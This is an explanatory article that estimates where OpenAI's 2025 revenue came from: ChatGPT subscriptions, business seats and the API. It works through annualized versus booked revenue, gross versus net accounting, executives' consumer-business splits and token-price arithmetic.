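# Where OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from: ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers and the API

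## What OpenAI sold in 2025 and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops language models and sells access to them. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot it released in November 2022 and still offers in a free basic version. In 2025 its revenue came mainly from individuals who subscribed to paid versions of ChatGPT, from employers and universities that bought it for their staff and students, and from developers who built OpenAI's models into their own software.

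OpenAI has not published how much of its 2025 revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers and the API. It has released totals, and parts of a breakdown have come from executives, leaked documents and outside data firms, but these figures use different definitions. For example, OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, while leaked audited accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion for the full year. These figures are compatible because annualized revenue measures the pace of sales at a given time, while the accounts record the year's actual revenue.

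### Products and prices

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, named the company's main lines of business: consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions with some usage-based charges, and a platform business that sells access to the models through an API. An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. These were the prices in 2025:

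| What OpenAI sold | Who paid | Price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | Individuals outside the US | 399 rupees (under $5) a month in India; local prices in some other countries |
| ChatGPT Plus | Individuals | $20 a month |
| ChatGPT Pro | Individuals | $200 a month |
| ChatGPT Business (Team until August 29) | Organizations, self-service | $30 per user a month, or $25 with annual billing |
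| ChatGPT Enterprise | Organizations, by contract | Up to $60 per user a month |
| ChatGPT Edu | Universities | $20 per user a month for small orders; a few dollars in bulk |
| API, GPT-5 (from August) | Developers and companies | $1.25 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens |
| API, GPT-5.2 (from December) | Developers and companies | $1.75 per million input tokens, $14 per million output tokens |
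| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft's cloud customers | Customers pay Microsoft; OpenAI gets a share |

Plus and Pro had simpler prices than Go. Pro launched in December 2024 at $200 a month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, and the company was still charging that a year later. OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month. That price included India's goods and services tax, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go in India at Rs 399 per month* (2025), so OpenAI's own revenue per subscriber was lower. The company then took Go to 170 more countries. Americans could not buy it until January 16, 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) gave a US price of $8 a month, so that price should not be used to estimate 2025 revenue.

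From November 4, 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of Go to anyone in India who signed up, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). A count of "subscribers" at the end of the year may therefore include people who paid nothing, as well as Pro users who paid more than forty times the Indian price of Go.

Organizations buy ChatGPT by the seat, meaning access for one user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Team* listed the self-service plan at $30 per seat a month, or $25 with annual billing. OpenAI renamed the plan Business in August 2025 without changing the price, according to its *ChatGPT Business Rename FAQ*. It has since lowered the price, and its *ChatGPT Business General FAQ* lists 2026 prices of $25 and $20 for standard seats.

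Enterprise and Edu seats are harder to price because OpenAI sells them by contract. The $60 in the table is a ceiling, and comes from December 2025 Bloomberg reporting summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Has Sold 700K ChatGPT Licenses to American Colleges*. Bloomberg also reviewed universities' purchase orders and found that schools buying in bulk paid only a few dollars per user a month, compared with the usual $20. The University of California, Davis paid $240 per user a year, or $20 a month, and later renewed at $144 a year. Seat counts are therefore a poor guide to revenue without the mix of customers.

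Organizations can also buy credits on top of their seats to get more use out of costly features such as image generation, the research tool Deep Research and the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise and Team plan*. Credits are optional for Business customers, while Enterprise and Edu customers buy a shared pool as part of their contract. Credit spending varies with use, much as an API bill does, but it is spending on ChatGPT. A Business subscription does not include API access, which is sold separately, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*.

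API customers pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. They pay one rate for the text they send to the model (input) and a higher rate for the text it produces (output). If a law firm's software sends GPT-5 a contract of 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 words, and gets back a summary of 1,000 tokens, the input costs 1.25 cents and the output 1 cent at the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*. The firm would have to run that request almost 900 times in a month to spend as much as one Plus subscriber. The real bill would probably be somewhat higher because developers also pay the output rate for the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 generates before it answers, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out.

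API prices changed during the year, while ChatGPT's mostly did not. By Willison's comparison, GPT-5 cost half as much as its predecessor GPT-4o for input and the same for output. GPT-5.2, released on December 11, cost 40% more per token than GPT-5 for both input and output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) defended the increase by saying that the new model needed fewer tokens to reach a given quality, and confirmed that subscription prices had not changed. Prices also varied widely by model, from 40 cents per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to $168 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Repeated input got a 90% discount on the standard GPT-5.2 model. So even where the number of tokens OpenAI processed is known, API revenue can't be calculated without also knowing which models processed them.

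Companies could also get OpenAI's models from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that the OpenAI API ran exclusively on Azure, its cloud computing service, and that customers could buy it either directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as the Copilot assistants. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it took in from OpenAI's models on Azure, according to reporting by the technology news outlet The Information that The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* summarizes. The companies kept Azure's exclusivity over the API when they rewrote their partnership in October 2025. They didn't loosen their ties until 2026, when Microsoft's license stopped being exclusive and the companies capped OpenAI's payments,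 according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rework Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026).

Advertising contributed nothing to 2025 revenue. OpenAI began testing ads on February 9, 2026, for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, according to its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In the January post, Friar mentions both ads and commerce (revenue from helping people buy things through ChatGPT), but describes commerce as recent and gives no figure for it.

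### Annualized and booked revenue

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate or ARR (annual recurring revenue), is a company's recent sales scaled up to a year. Booked revenue is what the company records in its accounts for a completed period. If a customer pays $300 up front for a year of ChatGPT Business, OpenAI books $25 each month as it delivers the service, rather than all $300 on the day of payment.

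The two measures are equal when a company's sales are flat, but far apart when sales are growing fast. A hypothetical company that sells $11 million of software in January and increases its monthly sales by $2 million each month would sell $33 million in December. It could then truthfully announce annualized revenue of $396 million, which is 12 times $33 million, but it would have booked only $264 million over the year, or two-thirds of that figure. If its monthly sales had instead grown from $11 million to $33 million by a constant percentage each month, more of the growth would have come late in the year, and it would have booked about $242 million, or 61% of the annualized figure.

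The choice of measure also changes each product's share of revenue, which matters more for working out where OpenAI's money came from. Suppose the same company earns $10 million a month from subscriptions all year, while monthly revenue from a usage-based product rises steadily from $1 million in January to $23 million in December. The usage-based product brings in $144 million of the year's $264 million, or 55%, but $23 million of December's $33 million, or 70%. Applying the December share to the full year would overstate that product's revenue by about $40 million.

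Companies can annualize revenue in different ways. An OpenAI spokesperson said in June 2025 that the company multiplied its current monthly revenue by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*. The Information later described a different calculation, four weeks of revenue times 13. For steady sales, the results would differ by only about 2%, because 13 four-week periods make 364 days and 12 times a 31-day month makes 372. A bigger problem is that not all of the revenue called "recurring" is sure to recur. Subscriptions continue until the customer cancels, but an API customer can double its use one month and drop it the next, and an annualized figure is accurate only if use stays steady.

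### The $10 billion figure of June 2025

OpenAI gave its clearest public definition of annualized revenue on June 9, 2025, when it said the figure had reached $10 billion. The total included consumer products, ChatGPT business products and the API, but excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to a CNBC report quoted in Willison's blog post *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches $10B in annual recurring revenue as ChatGPT adoption accelerates* (2025) reported the same definition that day.

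OpenAI was selling about $830 million a month of the products it counted, based on dividing the announced annual figure by 12. The company did not say how much came from each product.

Press coverage often confused annualized revenue, which is a pace, with the revenue earned in a year. CNBC wrote that "For all of last year, OpenAI was around $5.5 billion in ARR", though a run rate applies to a point in time rather than a whole year. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion*, correctly called the $10 billion annualized, but the Fortune article's headline referred to revenue OpenAI had "just achieved". As of June 2025, OpenAI had not earned $10 billion in revenue that year or in any earlier 12-month period.

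The exclusions are ambiguous. "Licensing revenue from Microsoft" might mean only payments for the use of OpenAI's technology in products like Copilot, or it might also cover OpenAI's share of Azure sales. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI did count its share of Azure sales. Either OpenAI changed its definition after June or the June exclusion never applied to Azure, and the company has not said which. OpenAI has also not published a threshold for "large one-time deals". The Decoder's June report says "custom contracts" instead, which would exclude many Enterprise customers if read literally. CNBC's wording is the safer guide, since OpenAI said it was counting ChatGPT's business products.

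Booked revenue includes any licensing fees and large one-off deals from 2025, which the annualized figure excludes. Including them raises booked revenue relative to the annualized figure, but growth during the year lowers it, very likely by more. Friar's January 2026 post, which gives the later $20 billion figure, neither repeats the June definition nor gives a new one.

### Gross and net accounting

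When a company sells through a partner, it has to decide whether to count the full price the customer pays as revenue (gross) or only the part it keeps (net). For OpenAI, this choice affects API revenue far more than ChatGPT revenue.

If a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models directly through OpenAI, OpenAI records $100 of revenue and treats the $20 it owes Microsoft as a cost. If the customer buys the same service through Azure, Microsoft collects the $100 and passes on $20, which OpenAI records as revenue. A customer who moved from Azure to OpenAI's own API would therefore contribute five times as much to OpenAI's revenue for the same usage.

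By contrast, according to The Decoder, when a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's rival Claude models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue. It lists the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing expense.

US accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on whether a company is the principal in a sale or an agent. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says this depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal when it sells through a cloud partner, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and what they argue to the regulator. The choice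 does not change profit, because recording $100 of revenue and an $80 payment to a partner leaves the same $20 as recording only $20 of revenue.

The choice between gross and net accounting affects comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, cites a person familiar with the numbers who said that gross accounting would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Axios reported, also from an unnamed source, that net accounting would take 6 to 10% off Anthropic's. The two adjustments aren't equal and opposite because the companies' shares of partner sales differ. Both estimates date from 2026, when the businesses were larger than in 2025, so neither can be used to correct the 2025 totals.

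It is safest not to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's API revenue directly, because Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sold through clouds, while OpenAI counts a fifth of the price of its models sold through Azure. Ranking the companies by API revenue would therefore partly reflect their contracts with cloud providers. OpenAI's API revenue also understates what customers spent on its models in 2025, by an amount that depends on how much they bought from Microsoft.

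### Two ways to divide the total

Reports split OpenAI's revenue either by product (ChatGPT and the API) or by customer (consumers and businesses, which OpenAI usually calls "enterprise"). The table shows how the two splits overlap.

| | Consumer customers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions | Business, Enterprise and Edu seats, with their credits |
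| **API** | Individuals buying tokens for personal projects | Companies and developers building products; OpenAI's share of Azure sales |

"ChatGPT revenue" is the whole top row, while "consumer revenue" is the left column. The difference between them is mostly the top right cell, the seats, which count as both ChatGPT revenue and business revenue. Imagine a company that earns $50 from individual subscribers, $30 from seats and $20 from its API. ChatGPT brings in $80, but consumers account for only $50. One reporter could write that 80% of the company's revenue comes from its chatbot and another that half comes from businesses, and both would be correct. A reader who took "ChatGPT" to mean "consumer" would think one of them was wrong, or would overestimate consumer subscriptions by $30.

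Because the two splits overlap, anyone who knows both can calculate revenue from seats by subtracting consumer revenue from ChatGPT revenue, or API revenue from business revenue. In the invented company, both calculations give $30. The two splits must cover the same period and use the same accounting basis. Subtracting a consumer share of December's annualized revenue from a ChatGPT share of the full year's booked revenue, for example, would give a meaningless number.

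OpenAI has said least about the bottom left cell. It has not disclosed whether a hobbyist with an API account counts as a consumer or a business. The sums are probably small, so counting all API revenue as business revenue should cause little error.

The labels describe who buys the product and are a poor guide to how people use it. OpenAI markets Plus for writing documents and analyzing data, but a freelancer who pays $20 a month for it and uses it only for work counts as a consumer. A student who plans a holiday with an Edu account counts as a business user, since OpenAI's count of paying business users included Edu along with Enterprise and Team, according to Paoli's article. Codex is also sold through more than one product. Plus subscribers get it with their plan, organizations can buy more of it with credits, and developers can pay for the models behind it through the API. Revenue from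 AI coding therefore appears in at least three cells of the table, and neither split shows it separately.

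## What Sarah Friar disclosed about total revenue and the consumer-business split

Friar gave OpenAI's fullest public account of its 2025 revenue in January 2026. She published three years of annualized revenue on January 18 and described the split between consumers and businesses in a CNBC interview three days later. She didn't give a dollar figure for either group, but her totals and percentages are enough to estimate one.

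### Three years of annualized revenue

Friar put annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, roughly tripling each year. She didn't say which month each figure came from, but they are almost certainly year-end levels, since OpenAI announced only $10 billion in June 2025.

Friar's totals and the June announcement together imply fairly steady growth through 2025. Annualized revenue had to grow about 11% a month both to get from $6 billion in December 2024 to $10 billion at the start of June and to pass $20 billion by December. This comparison is rough because Friar's totals may not exclude the same revenue as the June figure.

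Friar did not give a figure for any of the revenue lines she named or say which was largest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said separately that the API had added $1 billion of annualized revenue in a month. Friar's only statement about users was that weekly and daily counts were at record highs.

Friar mainly argued that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She put OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Her argument rests on only three years of data, and any two quantities that triple every year will appear to move together, whichever one drives the other.

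In March 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, and had since topped $25 billion. The $21.4 billion figure fits Friar's "$20B+" and is better for calculations because it is more exact.

How OpenAI calculated this figure is less clear. According to Muppidi in *Sources*, a short notice of the same story, the company multiplied its last four weeks of revenue by 12, rather than the 13 reported elsewhere. Twelve four-week periods cover only 336 days. If OpenAI did use 12, it took in about $1.78 billion in the last four weeks of the year, or about $23.2 billion over a full year at that pace. The dollar amounts calculated below could therefore be about 8% too low, though the percentages would not change.

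### The 70/30 and 60/40 splits

Friar gave the split in answer to a question that cited Anthropic's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told CNBC that the company's business was "maybe 80/20 on the enterprise side", according to interview excerpts that CNBC (2026) published on January 21. Becky Quick, a CNBC presenter at the World Economic Forum in Davos, repeated the ratio to Friar and asked what OpenAI was doing to keep its consumers and get them to pay more.

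CNBC left Friar out of those excerpts but released her interview as a podcast episode, Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026) quoted the exchange at length in *AI*, a newsletter post. Friar said she would have described the business as 70/30 consumer to enterprise "at the end of last year, sitting right here." She said the split was now 60/40 and that she expected it to be closer to 50/50 by the end of 2026.

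Her wording leaves the date of the 70/30 split unclear. In January 2026, "the end of last year" would normally mean December 2025. But "sitting right here" suggests she meant the previous Davos meeting, in January 2025, when she would have been describing the business at the end of 2024. Friar did attend that meeting. *OpenAI CFO calls Musk legal challenge competitive 'lawfare'* (Ghaffary and Volpicelli, 2025) reported on her remarks on January 21, 2025, exactly a year before the CNBC interview, and included a photograph of her in Davos.

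The revenue figures also make the earlier date more likely. If the split had been 70/30 in December 2025, annualized revenue would have been $15.0 billion from consumers and $6.4 billion from businesses. The total grew about 17% over January and February, so it was probably around $22.6 billion by January 21. A 60/40 split of that is $13.6 billion from consumers and $9.0 billion from businesses. Business revenue would have had to grow by 40% in three weeks while consumer revenue fell by almost a tenth, and nothing else known about OpenAI's January suggests that happened.

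In August 2026, Friar told shareholders, "We entered the year at 60-40", according to a person at the meeting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Her statement removes most of the remaining doubt that the consumer-business split was 70/30 at the end of 2024 and 60/40 at the end of 2025. That spring, she had also said that the business share was roughly 20% when she joined in 2024, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI's "Spud" Targets Enterprise as CFO Friar Reports 40% Revenue Shift*. A rise from 20% during 2024 to 30% at the end of that year and 40% a year later is plausible.

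Both of Friar's ratios divide OpenAI's whole revenue by type of customer. Some coverage made this less clear. EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*, for example, attributed the 40% to "ChatGPT's enterprise customers", which, read literally, would include workplace seats but not the API. Friar was also describing the current pace of sales ("today that number is"), so annualized revenue is the right total to apply the percentages to.

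### What the splits imply in dollars

The following table applies Friar's percentages to $6 billion for the end of 2024 and $21.4 billion for the end of 2025. OpenAI has not published the resulting dollar amounts for consumers and businesses.

| Annualized revenue | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $4.2 billion (70%) | $12.8 billion (60%) | $8.6 billion | 56% |
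| Business | $1.8 billion (30%) | $8.6 billion (40%) | $6.8 billion | 44% |
| Total | $6.0 billion | $21.4 billion | $15.4 billion | 100% |

Consumer revenue roughly tripled during 2025, while business revenue grew almost fivefold. Consumer revenue still grew by more in dollars because it started from a much larger base.

The 44% figure depends more on the rounding of the splits than on the revenue totals. Using Friar's $20 billion instead of $21.4 billion still gives 44%. But if the rounded 70/30 and 60/40 splits could each be off by two and a half percentage points, business could have supplied anywhere from 39% to 48% of the growth. Business very likely supplied somewhat less than half.

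Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions brought in nearly all of the estimated $12.8 billion in annualized consumer revenue. Workplace seats come on top of that, so ChatGPT accounted for at least about 60% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The API could have been bringing in roughly $8.6 billion at most. The true figure must be lower because organizations were also paying for seats, but Friar's split doesn't show how much lower.

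Friar said in the same interview that a million businesses were using OpenAI's platform. $8.6 billion divided among them is about $8,600 each a year, roughly the list price of 29 ChatGPT Business seats with annual billing. That average is believable, though a few very large customers could account for much of the revenue.

The 60/40 split describes the end of 2025. Business had a smaller share over the full year, so the consumer share was probably a little over 60%. Business would have brought in about 36% of the year's revenue if consumer and business revenue each grew by a constant percentage every month, or about 38% if each grew by a fixed dollar amount.

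### Later statements as a test

Friar sees OpenAI's accounts, so her percentages are better evidence than an outsider's guess. But she also had investors to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Sarah Friar*, a profile on the interview archive CEOInterviews.AI, and she made both of her January disclosures during that quarter. Quick had also just told her that Anthropic considered business customers a more reliable source of revenue, so Friar had a reason to round a business share of, say, 38% up to 40%.

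Friar has also been selective about when she gives numbers, so the available figures come disproportionately from times when OpenAI had good news. At the end of April, after reports of missed internal targets, she said that OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level", but the company declined to disclose its revenue, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). After a much stronger third quarter, she volunteered that annualized revenue had grown 77% in three months, to $50 billion.

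Still, executives have repeated the split often enough that their figures can be compared. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, then the chief revenue officer, said that business accounted for more than 40% of revenue and was on pace to match consumer revenue by the end of the year (Drecksler, 2026, *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales*). That is only slightly above the January figure, which suggests that the split changed little early in the year.

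At the August meeting, Friar told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, months ahead of the company's forecast. The Next Web reported in its headline that business revenue had overtaken "ChatGPT", which is a much stronger claim because organizations also pay for ChatGPT. Friar's reported remarks at the meeting don't imply that API revenue had exceeded ChatGPT revenue.

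Her figures for July make the crossover plausible. Total annualized revenue rose 20% from June and business revenue rose 32%, which she also said publicly at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, a Chinese report citing CNBC. Those growth rates raise the business share by a tenth (1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10). A share of about 45.5% in June, which is reasonable after "over 40%" in April, would therefore have reached half in July.

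Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said openly on November 4 that business customers brought in more than half of revenue and that the first half of the year had been quite difficult, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. By then, business revenue was slightly higher than consumer revenue.

OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late 2026 and was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Some reports of $70 billion from the same autumn refer to an attempt to restate current revenue, and others refer to a forecast.

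Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion and explained that the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners.

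Reports disagree about who produced the $70 billion figure. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) collects the accounts: the Financial Times attributed the figure to OpenAI's investors, The Information's source blamed one unnamed investor's estimate, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors. The unnamed investor's estimate came after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% since the end of June. Adding 70% to the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion, so the investor may have started from the wrong month.

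Bloomberg reported on October 9 that OpenAI expected to have at least $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. OpenAI looks unlikely to reach that target, since revenue was flat through November and the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections.

Booked revenue also supports the lower figure for September. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that Brockman put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion. If annualized revenue rose from about $28 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, it averaged around $39 billion, and a quarter of that is just under $10 billion. If it had grown at the same rate but ended at $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been more than $13 billion.

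The estimate of consumer growth in 2025 can also be checked against the third quarter, when OpenAI added more consumer revenue than in the whole of the previous year, according to Mills. By Friar's figures, annualized revenue grew by about $22 billion between the end of June and the end of September. Business revenue more than doubled in that time, according to Mills, and ended above $25 billion. It therefore grew by at least $12.5 billion, which leaves at most about $9.3 billion for consumers. Since consumer revenue grew by less than that in 2025, the estimate of $8.6 billion from the Davos splits is consistent with this limit.

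A 70/30 split in December 2025 would fail the same check. Consumer revenue would have ended the year at $15.0 billion, about $10 billion more than a year earlier, even if consumers had supplied 80% of revenue then.

However, the check is sensitive to rounding. Other accounts put the quarter's growth at just over 70% rather than 77%. At exactly 70%, the limit on consumer growth in 2025 falls to about $8.1 billion, slightly below the estimate, so consumer subscriptions may have grown slightly less that year than Friar's round percentages imply.

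## Sam Altman's statement that the API added $1 billion in a month

Friar's split combines the API with workplace seats. On January 22, 2026, the day after her CNBC interview, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had added more than $1 billion of annual recurring revenue in the past month "just from our API business". He also wrote that people thought of the company "mostly as ChatGPT". He didn't give the API's total revenue.

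### What the $1 billion measures

An extra $1 billion of annualized revenue adds about $83 million to monthly sales. If API customers had been spending a hypothetical $300 million a month in late December, they would have been spending about $383 million a month by late January. Altman's statement would also be true if their monthly spending had risen from $100 million to $183 million.

Business Insider's headline presented this increase as a monthly total. The headline, which is preserved in Briefly's *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month*, said the money came from something unrelated to ChatGPT. The article quoted Altman accurately but also described "a billion-dollar month". API sales of $1 billion a month would be $12 billion a year, more than half of OpenAI's revenue at the time. They would also exceed the roughly $9 billion that Friar's 60/40 split implies for all business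 customers that week, including seats.

The Decoder's article *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* interpreted the post correctly. It put the increase at about 5% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue and noted that the API's share was still unknown.

The API added as much annualized revenue in that month as it had in total less than two years earlier. In March 2024 its annualized revenue was $1 billion, triple its level in mid-2023, according to The Information.

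### Why little of the gain belongs to 2025

The month Altman described ran from about December 22 to January 22, so only ten days of it fell in 2025. Even if the whole increase had arrived on the first of those days, it would have added $27 million to the year's booked revenue of $13.07 billion. If it built up evenly over the month, it added about $4 million.

Altman may also have been comparing two four-week periods, since OpenAI reportedly uses four weeks of sales to calculate annualized revenue. In that case the later period would have started on December 26, with 22 of its 28 days in January. If he compared single weeks, a quiet Christmas week could have exaggerated the increase, because companies probably use less software when their offices are closed.

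OpenAI's total annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion at the end of December to just over $25 billion in February, or about $1.8 billion a month. The API's $1 billion is a little over half of that monthly increase, which is surprisingly large given that the API and workplace seats together make up 40% of revenue.

The $1 billion would also have accounted for about all the growth in business revenue in an average month. OpenAI (2026) said on March 31 that business customers brought in "more than 40%" of revenue. If their share was 42% in February, business revenue had grown from about $8.6 billion to $10.5 billion in two months, or just under $1 billion a month, which would leave no growth from seats. At 45%, it would have grown by about $1.3 billion a month, leaving some growth from seats. The business share may have risen well above 40%, or the API may have had an unusually good month.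 Altman might also have been counting new sales without subtracting lost ones, though "added" normally suggests a net increase.

### How tokens become revenue

The discount for repeated (cached) input can roughly halve an API customer's bill. On GPT-5.2, this input costs 17.5 cents per million tokens instead of $1.75, according to *GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's price page for the model. Output costs $14 per million.

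Suppose a retailer uses GPT-5.2 to answer customers' questions. Each request contains 15,000 tokens of instructions and product information that never change, plus 5,000 tokens about the customer and the order. The reply is 1,000 tokens. With the caching discount, the repeated text costs about 0.26 cents, the new text 0.88 cents and the reply 1.4 cents, for a total of about 2.5 cents. Without the discount, the same request would cost 4.9 cents.

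A retailer sending a million of these requests a month would pay OpenAI about $25,000 a month. OpenAI would need roughly 3,300 new customers of that size to add $1 billion of annualized revenue.

The average price in this example is $1.21 per million tokens, which is lower than the list price for input because most of the tokens are cached. Real customers' averages vary widely. Customers who can wait for their results pay half the standard rate and those who want priority pay double, according to *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum. Large customers can also reserve capacity for at least 30 days at a time and pay upfront, according to OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, so some API revenue depends on how much capacity customers reserve, even if they don't use all of it.

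### What OpenAI's token volumes imply

OpenAI has published two figures for API volume, one from before Altman's post and one from after it. Altman said at the company's developer conference on October 6, 2025 that the API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's page for the event gives the same number and adds that 4 million developers had built with its models (OpenAI, 2025). By March 31, 2026, the volume was more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

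October's volume of 6 billion tokens a minute is equivalent to about 3.15 quadrillion tokens a year. Each dollar of average price per million tokens would bring in $3.15 billion a year at that volume, and $7.9 billion at March's.

The table below applies three price assumptions to both volumes. The October column uses GPT-5 prices and the March column uses GPT-5.2 prices. The last row uses prices for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model whose input price was a fifth of GPT-5's. Its other prices are assumed to be a fifth of GPT-5's too.

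| Price assumption | Average price per million tokens | Annual pace at October 2025 volume | Annual pace at March 2026 volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no caching, 10% of tokens are output | $2.13 (October), $2.98 (March) | $6.7 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Large model, same mix as the retailer | $0.86 (October), $1.21 (March) | $2.7 billion | $9.5 billion |
| GPT-5 mini, same mix as the retailer | $0.17 | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |

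The October estimates run from $0.5 billion to $6.7 billion, so it is hard to estimate revenue from token volumes alone. OpenAI hasn't said whether its token figures are averages or peaks. If they are peaks, every estimate in the table is too high.

The $23.5 billion figure can't be right, because it is nearly all of OpenAI's annualized revenue early in 2026, which was $25 billion. Even if business customers supplied 45% of that total, they were spending only about $11 billion a year. So API customers can't have paid more than about $1.40 per million tokens on average in March, and they probably paid much less, because the $11 billion also includes what organizations spent on seats.

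OpenAI's internal finances give a better estimate of its API revenue in 2025. Its direct sales to businesses reached nearly $2 billion that year, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Microsoft's OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* (Nayar, 2026). "Direct sales to businesses" could be read to include ChatGPT seats, but Nayar compares the figure with Microsoft's revenue from "selling the same models", which suggests that it refers to the API. The amount is also far too low to include seats, since Friar's splits imply that business customers brought in almost $5 billion of 2025's booked revenue.

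Direct API sales of nearly $2 billion would be slightly above an internal forecast of $1.8 billion. They also fit the token volumes. If customers had used tokens at October's rate of 6 billion a minute all year, they would have paid an average of about 63 cents per million. Volume was probably lower before October, so the average price was probably higher. If average volume was two-thirds of October's, for example, the price was about 95 cents. Prices in this range are plausible for a mix of large and small models with substantial caching.

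The $2 billion also allows a rough estimate of the API's annualized revenue at the end of the year. OpenAI's total revenue for the year was about 61% of its annualized revenue at year-end. If the same was true of the API, its annualized revenue was about $3.3 billion in December. If the API grew as fast as business revenue overall, it was closer to $4 billion. Based on these estimates, Altman's $1 billion would be an increase of 25 to 30% in a month.

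### What may have caused the increase

In his post, Altman gave no reason for the increase. The simplest explanation is that customers were using many more tokens. Between October 6 and March 31, API volume grew by at least 9 billion tokens a minute, an average rise of about 1.6 billion tokens a minute each month. At the retailer's average price of $1.21 per million, an extra 1.6 billion tokens a minute is worth about $1 billion a year. The API may therefore have had several months like the one Altman described. This estimate depends on the price, though, and OpenAI has not published monthly volumes that would show whether growth was unusually fast in January.

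The 40% price increase for GPT-5.2, which Willison called "rare", may also have contributed, since OpenAI released the model only eleven days before Altman's month began. But it probably explains only a small part of the gain. For it to explain the whole $1 billion, customers spending $2.5 billion a year would have had to switch to GPT-5.2 within the month. That would be most of the API's revenue, and some customers had presumably switched already. If the new model used fewer tokens, bills would also have risen by less than 40%.

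The evidence for large contracts is weaker. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI adds $1B in API ARR in a single month* (2026), a summary of a technology podcast, credits enterprise deals, including a major one with the workplace-software company ServiceNow, and attributes OpenAI's momentum to its efforts to sell to large businesses. It quotes no one from OpenAI on this and gives no value for the ServiceNow deal. If OpenAI was annualizing recent sales, as it says it does, the deal could not have raised the annualized figure until ServiceNow started paying for tokens or reserved capacity.

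Business Insider named two other API customers, Perplexity and Harvey, but didn't link either to the January increase or say how much they spent. Perplexity uses OpenAI's models for part of its search and answer service, and Harvey sells software that helps lawyers with research and drafting. OpenAI's API revenue can grow without new customers because companies like these pay more when their own customers ask more questions.

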